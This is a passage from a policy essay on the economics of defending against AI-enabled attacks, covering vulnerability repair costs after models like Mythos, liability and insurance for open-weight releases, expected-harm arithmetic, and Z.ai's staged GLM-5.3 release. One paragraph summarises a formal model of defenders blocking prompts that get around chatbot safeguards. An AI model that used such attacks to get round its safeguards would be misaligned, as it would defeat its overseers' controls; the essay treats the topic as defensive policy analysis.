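The second condition probably fails for defense against many missiles at once. If defenders fire one interceptor at each of ten missiles and 90% hit, one missile gets through. When both sides have ten times as many weapons, ten missiles get through, so the damage keeps growing. Adding interceptors doesn't eventually stop every missile, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens for later research, so their result may not hold for spam or biological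 attacks.

Mozilla thinks saturation is within reach for Firefox. After fixing the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found, it said that "the defects are finite" and that developers can finally find them all. But Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand and add flaws faster than AI can find them. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

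New flaws can prevent saturation. Yun and colleagues modeled a case in which AI quadruples the rates at which flaws appear, are attacked and are repaired. The typical number of open flaws stayed the same, so defenders gained nothing from the larger scale.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a related result about attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. If the number of possible attacks is finite, defenders eventually block all of them, as long as testing always has some chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. But with 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one in a given week, the proof guarantees a 90% chance of complete protection only after 185 weeks.

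Defenders can finish much faster if each repair blocks a whole family of similar attacks. If each test tries one of the 1,000 attacks at random, defenders need about 7,500 tests on average to repair them one by one. If the attacks fall into 50 equal families and one repair blocks a family, they need about 225 tests. But if new kinds of attack keep appearing, defenders may eventually block each one and still have some unblocked at any given moment.

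This assumes that defenders make the effort, and Murphy and Stone object that many companies won't, at least until somebody attacks them. In the table above, a company that never searches for flaws stays at *D* = 0, and every flaw the attacker finds is usable. Saturation may therefore protect Firefox while leaving a local manufacturer's old ordering system open to attack.

### Early access for a few, or help for everyone

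Where one success protects everybody, early access for a few capable teams can be enough. If ten independent teams each have a 20% chance, at least one will succeed 89% of the time, so giving the model to thousands more could add at most 11 percentage points. If the ten share the blind spots described earlier, that figure drops to 25%, and outsiders with other tools and knowledge could add far more. A developer choosing early partners should therefore look for teams that work differently. Making one team responsible for each important program also helps, since otherwise each may wait for another to do the work.

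Where every member has to be protected, helping the strongest ones achieves little. Suppose 199 of the company's sites each have a 99.9% chance of holding, and the last one has a 50% chance. The chance that all 200 hold is then 41%. Making the 199 good sites perfect would raise this only to 50%, but bringing the weak site up to their level would raise it to 82%. This is a reason to direct subsidies to the least protected members and to set minimum standards for all of them.

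Wide access to AI models also matters more here, because each organization has its own systems to check. Organizations face obstacles to using these models besides a shortage of staff. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools without standard ways to test their quality, while attackers can use unreliable tools freely.

Sometimes defenders can avoid the weakest-link problem by letting one organization act for all the others. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when a website's owner fixes its code, the fix can take effect immediately, without users having to do anything. A small clinic that keeps its appointments on such a site gets the fix at the same time as a large hospital, whereas a clinic with its own server has to install the fix itself.

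## Who pays for the defense?

A developer that publishes a model's weights pays for little of the protection that the release requires. Most of the burden falls on banks, hospitals, schools, volunteer programmers and people the defenses fail to protect. Economists call this an externality, a cost borne by people who had no part in the decision. Even a harm that is easy to defend against can be expensive for them.

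### When a release pays only for its developer

Commey writes a developer's payoff from a release as

payoff = π − χ × *J*

where π is the developer's profit, *J* is the total harm, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the share of that harm the developer bears, for example through lawsuits. If χ is 0, the developer can ignore the harm, and if χ is 1, the developer pays for all of it. To apply the formula to defense, *J* has to include what people spend on protection as well as the damage that still gets through.

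Suppose an open model would cause $100 million in fraud if nobody responded. Banks spend $25 million on better checks, which reduce the fraud to $5 million. The checks prevent 95% of the damage, but the release still costs $30 million in total. An analyst who counted only the remaining fraud would put the cost at $5 million.

If the release earns the developer $10 million and causes $30 million in harm, of which the developer bears 10%, its payoff is 10 − 0.1 × 30, or $7 million. The net result for everyone, including the developer, is 10 − 30, a loss of $20 million. The release is profitable for the developer as long as it bears less than a third of the harm.

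A developer can profit from a model it gives away. Commey points out that an open release can establish a technical standard, attract companies that build compatible products, and undercut a competitor's paid model.

### Bills from 2026

The best-documented costs come from repairing software flaws that closed models found. Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to work alongside 3,000 of its own technical staff, according to *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026). The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, feared that without the contractors it could not work through Mythos's findings quickly enough.

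Moynihan put the cost at over $200 million, but that figure also includes work the bank had to do after regulators penalized it over money laundering. CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a Chinese trade report, notes that he did not separate the two. At an assumed $100 an hour, 1,000 full-time contractors would cost about $52 million a quarter, not counting the bank's own staff. Moynihan expects the cost to fall after the first wave of repairs. The bank can afford it more easily than most organizations, since it expects its AI projects to bring in at least $250 million this year.

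Customers also bear some of the burden, because rapid patching can interrupt service. In the spring, banks were fixing some flaws within days that they might previously have left for weeks, and a source at one bank expected more frequent shutdowns, according to ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. In November, Moynihan blamed recent banking outages on this kind of patching (Betz 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

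Volunteer maintainers, unlike banks, can't pass their costs on to customers and shareholders. Nearly 70% of websites use PHP, the programming language whose flaws caused October's rush to patch, yet a few volunteers maintain it in their free time. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, argues that corporations should contribute both money and people. Luta Security, a vulnerability disclosure company, describes open-source maintainers as "drowning" in AI-generated reports.

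Anthropic's OSS Scanner shifts the work of checking results from Anthropic to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had found no vulnerability in 19 of the 34 published reports about their program and had yet to assess nine. If each of the 25 completed assessments took two hours, the maintainers spent 50 hours to confirm six minor flaws.

Curl may be an unfavorable case, because programmers have examined its code for decades and may have left few serious flaws to find. Maintainers also don't have to use the scanner. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, considers the worry about false reports somewhat outdated because organizations have become better at using Mythos and similar models, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Even if every report were correct, somebody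 would still have to write and test the patches.

### What openness adds to the bill

Bank of America would have had to pay this bill even if no developer had published a model's weights. The flaws were already in the software, and a closed model found them. An open release is responsible only for the cost it adds. Suppose a bank plans to spend $50 million on repairs over a year, and the release of a similar open model forces it to finish in six months, at a cost of $60 million. The release then adds $10 million in repair costs, plus any damage from attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

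The bigger difference is that a closed model has a provider who can monitor its use, withdraw access and help pay for the response. Anthropic pledged $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing partners and other qualifying customers, according to Quartz. The credits cover use of Anthropic's models but don't pay the programmers who fix the flaws the models find.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this work, since it can earn money when the banks it has alarmed search their software for flaws. Mike Krieger, one of its leaders, said its prices should be low enough to encourage use but high enough to be "funding the business", according to The Star's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026).

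The developer of an open model can't fund defenses by charging a fee for each use, because people can run the model on their own computers without paying. A wealthy developer could still contribute to a defense fund, but it couldn't withdraw the model if defenses cost more than expected.

Attackers can copy and run existing models at little extra cost. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) contrast this with biological weapons, where the expense of setting up a laboratory limits abuse. They expect AI hacking agents to favor attackers in the short term, though the technology may eventually let more organizations afford to test their own security.

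### Benefits the developer doesn't collect

Supporters of open models reply that this accounting includes the costs to other people but omits the benefits to them, such as free security tools and more privacy for hospital records. Competition from free models may also lower the price of closed ones. The developer collects little or none of this value, so it may release too little rather than too much.

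Keeping a model closed can also harm others. Commey notes that it protects a developer's subscription income, its data about users and users' dependence on its products, whether or not it makes anyone safer. If small hospitals and volunteer programmers lose a useful defensive tool, the developer doesn't bear that loss.

To include this in the example, suppose the release also brings other people $40 million in benefits.

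| Benefits to others ($ million) | Share of harm the developer bears | Developer's payoff ($ million) | Result for everybody ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7 | −20 |
| 0 | 100% | −20 | −20 |
| 40 | 10% | 7 | 20 |
| 40 | 100% | −20 | 20 |

Making the developer pay for all the harm prevents a release that would leave society worse off when there are no outside benefits. With $40 million in outside benefits, the release would leave society better off, but the rule still prevents it because the developer collects none of those benefits. A government that wants such releases could hold developers responsible for harm and also subsidize useful open models.

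The reply is a good objection to counting only costs, but it depends on benefits that nobody has measured well. A positive total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A free programming tool doesn't help a retired person who has lost their savings to a scammer, or a woman whose colleague has made a sexual image of her.

### Ways to move the cost

| Measure | Who pays | Does it work if the model's developer is anonymous or foreign? | Main incentive |
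|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-funded security work | The developer | Only if the developer volunteers or a government can compel it | A required payment discourages costly releases, while a voluntary gift has little effect |
| Public funding of open-source maintenance | Taxpayers | Yes | Maintainers can repair more, but companies may leave the cost to the state |
| Government clearinghouse | Taxpayers and participating companies | Yes | Companies can share findings and avoid duplicate work |
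| Liability | The developer, or its insurer | Foreign developers only if courts can reach them, anonymous ones hardly ever | Developers test more and may release less |
| Insurance for possible victims | Policyholders, through premiums | Yes | Policyholders improve security if that lowers their premiums |
| Fraud reimbursement | Banks, and indirectly their customers and shareholders | Yes | Banks stop more suspicious payments |

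Only developer funding and liability can raise χ, the share of the harm the developer bears. The other measures deal with the damage or the repairs, so they work no matter who built the model, but they don't change the developer's reasons for releasing it.

**Developer-funded security work.** In March 2026, seven large technology companies announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, that pays for about 60 engineers for one year. By comparison, Bank of America alone added 1,000 contractors. Companies that don't develop leading AI models also contribute. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, raised its annual open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million (Miricioiu, 2026, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*).

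Voluntary funding leads to free-riding, since every company benefits from a safer PHP whether or not it pays. A government could instead require developers to fund defenses before a release, in proportion to the risk it adds. But a developer abroad could publish the weights without paying, and people in the country that made the rule could still download them.

**Public funding of open-source maintenance.** Taxpayers can fund work that benefits everybody but that no single company has enough reason to pay for. In October, NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation, announced grants to 47 projects from a fund that the European Commission supports. The projects include programming tools, search software and an open design for a wind turbine, so a grant to open-source developers doesn't necessarily pay for security repairs. Governments that want faster patches need to pay maintainers specifically for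 security work.

A policy proposal published by CyberScoop recommends federal incentives for companies to help maintain the open-source code they use. Companies would contribute money, engineers and help with AI-written patches, and the incentives would include purchasing rules that reward those that take part. The companies that save money by using free software would then pay for more of its upkeep.

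On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, ranks them and coordinates repairs. The Treasury Department manages it. According to the launch announcement, the program uses "existing authorities and resources" (White House, 2026). The announcement does not promise maintainers new money.

A clearinghouse could reduce maintainers' work by removing false and duplicate reports before they arrive. But Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Most researchers will probably keep reporting to vendors and maintainers directly.

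Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon center that handles the reports, doesn't have enough funded analysts for a program of this size. Without more money, the center could take weeks or months to get to a report. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Supporters see more value in telling hospitals and power companies which patches are urgent, or how to protect a machine they can't patch.

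**Liability.** If victims can sue a developer for harm it could reasonably have prevented, the developer has a reason to test its model more carefully and perhaps to withhold it. But victims have to prove which model the criminal used and that it contributed to their loss, which is harder when no provider has a record of the model's use.

In the example above, the developer stops profiting only if it bears more than a third of the harm. If courts could trace only a fifth of the harm to the release, χ would be 0.2 and the release would still be profitable. Courts can sometimes collect from a foreign company that has property or customers in the country, but victims can't sue a developer they can't identify. A small developer may also go bankrupt before paying all the victims.

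Blame may also depend on who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. A vendor that ignored a known flaw for a year may deserve more of the blame than the developer of the model used to find it. Strict liability for open-model developers could discourage useful releases while giving such vendors no reason to fix their products.

Insurance protects businesses from ruin, but it doesn't transfer the added cost of attacks to the developer of the open model that made them more likely. Suppose 1,000 small businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to hackers in a year. Their average loss is $10,000, so an insurer could cover each of them for somewhat more than that. If an open model doubles the chance of an attack, the average loss rises to $20,000 and the businesses pay higher premiums.

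Insurers can encourage better defenses by charging less to businesses that install patches quickly. This works less well if one flaw affects thousands of policyholders, because the insurer then has to pay many claims at once. A model developer can also buy insurance against lawsuits, and the premium would discourage risky releases if insurers could judge the risk. But the developer has little reason to buy it without a realistic threat of lawsuits.

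**Fraud reimbursement.** Since October 2024, British banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to criminals. The rules cover up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving companies each pay half. The sending bank therefore has a reason to question unusual payments, and the receiving bank has a reason to close accounts that criminals use. Neither bank has to determine whether AI wrote the scam messages or who developed the model.

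Early figures from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator showed that payment companies returned more than 80% of the money lost in the claims the rules covered. Most of this loss therefore moved from victims to the companies, but the figures don't measure how much fraud the rules prevented. Reimbursement could make some customers less careful, so companies can deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse to pay customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people.

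The rules protect individuals, small charities and the smallest businesses, so the building firm in the earlier email example would qualify only if it were very small. The rules also exclude payments sent abroad and transfers to a cryptocurrency account the victim controls. People who lose their savings in a long investment scam may therefore still bear the whole loss.

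## How should a release decision count a defense that does not exist yet?

A future defense should lower the estimated risk of a release only in proportion to the chance that it will be working when people need it. Too much optimism is harder to correct than too much caution, because the developer can't take back an open model's weights if the defense never arrives.

### Four states of a defense

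| State | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Widely deployed | Spam filters at large email providers | Only maintenance and updates |
| Available but not deployed | Elastomeric masks, which anyone can buy | Somebody to pay for, store and distribute them |
| Technically feasible | Metagenomic monitoring of a whole country, which exists only as pilot projects | A builder, a budget and a schedule |
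| Hoped for | A drug that works against a whole family of viruses | The discovery itself |

Under the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, a defense counts as existing only if it is widely deployed. The other defenses in the table are forecasts, some with better evidence than others. The best evidence for masks is a purchase order, and the best evidence for a new drug is a trial result.

The same defense can be in different states for different people. A patch may be widely deployed in a browser that updates itself but only available for a hospital scanner whose owner hasn't installed it. So the reviewer has to ask which state the defense is in for the people the model endangers.

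Some planned defenses never arrive, even when they are well funded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War program by the United States to make nuclear arsenals obsolete by shooting down incoming missiles. Despite heavy investment, an impenetrable shield proved unfeasible. A government that had counted on the shield in 1985 would have badly underestimated the danger it faced.

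### What a 60% chance is worth

Suppose an open model will be in use for ten months before a better one replaces it. During that time it adds $100 million of harm if a certain defense is missing, and $10 million if the defense is in place. If there is a 60% chance that the defense is in place in time, the expected harm is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = $46 million.

If we counted the defense as certain, the result would be $10 million, less than a quarter of that. The next table repeats the calculation with an invented probability for each state.

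| State of the defense | Chance that it works in time | Expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Widely deployed | 95% | 14.5 |
| Available but not deployed | 60% | 46 |
| Technically feasible | 25% | 77.5 |
| Hoped for | 5% | 95.5 |

The expected harm is an average, but the actual harm will be either $10 million or $100 million. An average is a reasonable guide for someone making many small decisions of this kind, but a poor one for a single release whose bad outcome is a pandemic.

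The $46 million estimate also depends on the defense, if it comes, being in place from the first day. If it comes after a month instead, the model does $10 million of harm in the first month and $1 million in each of the other nine, for a total of $19 million. The expected harm then rises to 0.6 × $19 million + 0.4 × $100 million, or $51.4 million. If the defense takes five months, the expected harm is $73 million.

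### Why an irrevocable release makes waiting more valuable

Now suppose the model also brings $5 million of benefits a month, or $50 million in all, and that after one month everyone will know whether the defense works. The developer can publish the weights now, offer the model through its own servers and withdraw it if the defense fails, or wait a month and publish only if the defense works.

| Choice | Net result if the defense works ($ million) | Net result if it fails ($ million) | Expected result ($ million) |
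|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 31 | −50 | −1.4 |
| Offer it on the developer's servers, and withdraw it if the defense fails | 31 | −5 | 16.6 |
| Wait a month, and publish only if the defense works | 36 | 0 | 21.6 |

For simplicity, the example assumes that the hosted and open models have the same monthly benefits and harms, so the $18 million difference between publishing and hosting comes entirely from being able to withdraw the hosted model. Waiting is better still because the model does more harm than good during the unprotected month. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open.

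Waiting isn't always the better choice. If the benefits were $12 million a month, the release would be worthwhile even without the defense, and a delay would only lose a month of them. Waiting also doesn't help if nobody uses the month to learn anything. A competitor may publish a similar model in the meantime, and then much of the harm happens anyway. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open.

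Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of arithmetic in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Car insurers can estimate the chance of an accident from millions of past ones, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI risk have neither comparable data nor fixed rules to work from, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

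The objection is strong against a single number for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but weaker against an estimate of the chance that a defense arrives on time, because governments and hospitals have a record of meeting or missing deadlines. For example, the White House missed the deadline for its rules on DNA orders.

A reviewer can also calculate how high the chance of the defense being built must be to justify publishing now, instead of guessing the exact chance. In the example, it must exceed 56% if the defense would work from the first day, or 62% if it would take a month. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 56% from 62%, so an estimate of 60% would not show whether to publish. But if the defense has no builder and no budget, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the chance is below 56%.

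### Building defenses or limiting who has the capability

People who agree that a defense is missing still disagree about what to do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build the defense rather than restrict the model. They call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Like Toner, they expect such policies to become more intrusive over time. They think enforcing them would require restricting open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones.

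Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of encryption. The US government argued that encryption would help criminals, restricted the export of encryption software, and started a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The precedent is a good reason to be wary of restricting tools that defenders need, but it is less useful for judging a model that could help design a virus, because encryption mainly protects its users.

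Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it favors defense. They would limit one that favors attack and could cause a catastrophe, and they consider the matter debatable when a technology favors attack but the harm stays local. They include biology and critical infrastructure among the cases to limit because defenses arrive slowly in both. They propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Verified researchers could still use such models through a provider.

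Despite this contrast, the two sides agree on several points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders more time. Both also favor screening DNA orders.

The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that developers can use promised resilience to excuse a release. A developer can cite a screening law that Congress is considering, publish the weights, and have no further obligation if the bill fails. Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of American government makes such a failure quite likely. They call its record on resilience "underwhelming", because resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

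An equally good reply to Hendrycks and colleagues is that restricting a model can lead officials to neglect defenses. If they believe a dangerous model is locked away, upgrading a hospital's computers seems less urgent. If somebody then leaks the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train such a model, the protection from restricting it disappears at once.

The benefit of delaying a release depends largely on how the time is used. With the earlier figures, suppose a restriction delays a release by a year, and the defense starts with a 20% chance of being ready, for an expected harm of $82 million. If the government spends the year raising that chance to 60%, the expected harm falls to $46 million. If it does nothing, the expected harm is still $82 million but comes a year later.

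Özcan and colleagues take a middle position. They would release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced, and would invest in society's preparedness at the same time. The developer would then have to show that a defense works, rather than critics having to show that it will fail.

The argument for resilience is stronger for ordinary software, where a restriction lasts only months and owners can use that time to repair flaws. For a model with expert skill in virology, the argument for restriction is stronger, because several of the defenses are still only proposed or hoped for and one failure could kill millions of people. But restriction works only while every capable developer takes part, so governments would still have to build the defenses.

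### Comparing exposure with what a society can absorb

A framework that Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai published in November 2026 tries to include both the model and its surroundings in one judgment. Tse and colleagues estimate a release's exposure from three things:

- **Deployment environment**, meaning where people will run the model and under what rules and oversight.
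- **Threat source**, meaning who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to groups with as much computing power as a developer.
- **Enabling capability**, meaning what a well-resourced user could get out of the model by training it further, rather than how it behaves as released.

They compare this exposure with societal resilience, which determines how much risk a society can safely absorb. A release is unacceptable when exposure exceeds that amount. Suppose a model's exposure is 50 on some scale. A country that can absorb 70 could accept the release, while one that can absorb 30 could not. If the weaker country spent three years improving its hospitals and networks until it could absorb 60, it could accept the same model too.

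The result places a model in a green, yellow, or red zone. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, but they should stage or restrict the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, only measures outside the model remain. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the whole series of releases periodically, because small increases in risk can add up.

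The 50, 70 and 30 above are invented, because Tse and colleagues provide no scale. They ask for a "holistic judgment" and list contributions to resilience, such as public education, better computer security and mandatory DNA screening, without explaining how much each should count. Two careful reviewers could therefore put the same model in different zones. A developer that wants to publish a model has a reason to judge resilience generously, and Z.ai, which helped write the framework, publishes open models.

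Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the receiving society at the time of release. Taken literally, this means a screening law that takes effect next year would not count. This rule is stricter than the expected-harm calculation, but harder to abuse.

The framework works less well across borders. A developer can't publish weights only in the country that can absorb 70, because people in the other country will download them. A reviewer could add up the expected losses from fraud in each country, but with a contagious virus, even a country with excellent defenses depends for its safety on countries with poor ones.

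### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai built it by training GLM-5.2 further and wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real flaws, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws but did not intend such a large gain in exploiting them.

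Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks of further tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in the meantime the company gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and offered to scan the code of open-source projects. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). An American and a Japanese assessment from outside the company came later. Fasano and colleagues mention the American one in their analysis for Anthropic, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported the Japanese one.

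| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the weights became public |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | −14 |
| August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights | 0 |
| September 17 | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation publishes its assessment | 20 |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its analysis | 32 |
| October 30 | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its assessment | 63 |

A partner who found a flaw on the first day might have had a patch by August 28, but most users would not have installed it by then. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and release preparations. Neither condition requires anyone to have repaired the flaws the model can exploit.

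The outside assessments could have informed the decision only if Z.ai had given the assessors the weights privately and waited for the results. By the time those results appeared, it was too late to withhold the model. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in one month, although one person or company can account for many of these.

The license does little to replace the lost control. It requires a security review only from organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Criminals are unlikely to be in that group or to obey a license.

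DeepLearning.AI's report suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. In British and American government tests, Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, tested without safeguards, did so in an average of 20. But on Z.ai's version of that test, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so Kimi K3's result in the government tests offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3.

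The staged release was still better than publishing everything on August 14, because it gave some defenders a head start and everybody a warning. A stronger version would tie publication to an event instead of a date. For example, Z.ai could have waited until maintainers had patched most of the serious flaws its partners found, with a final deadline so that one slow project couldn't block the release forever.

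### Questions for a reviewer

Five questions show how much credit a defense deserves. The table applies them to an easy case and a hard one.

| Question | An open model that writes better phishing emails | An open model as capable as an expert virologist |
|---|---|---|
| Does the defense exist? | Yes. Sender checks and spam filters are widely deployed. | Partly. DNA screening has gaps, masks are available, and broad antiviral drugs are only hoped for. |
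| Who has to deploy it? | Mostly a few large email providers | Every DNA supplier, as well as governments and employers |
| By when? | It is already running. | The US screening rules take full effect in October 2027, and a large mask stockpile is only a proposal. |
| At whose cost? | The email providers', as part of their normal service | Suppliers' and taxpayers', including about $2 billion for masks |
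| How will people notice if it fails? | Users report scams that reach them. | Test orders can expose poor screening, but other failures may become visible only when people fall ill. |

For phishing, the reviewer can count email filters at their measured effectiveness. If more phishing emails get through after the release, providers will find out and can improve the filters, though some people will lose money first. The reviewer has to assess cloned voices and long investment scams separately, because email filters don't stop those.

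For the virology model, the reviewer should credit DNA screening only for its current coverage and give the hoped-for drugs almost no weight. This favors keeping the weights private and letting verified researchers use the model through a provider. The reviewer can also name evidence that would change the decision, such as realistic test orders showing that nearly all suppliers, including those that serve only private customers, refuse dangerous requests.
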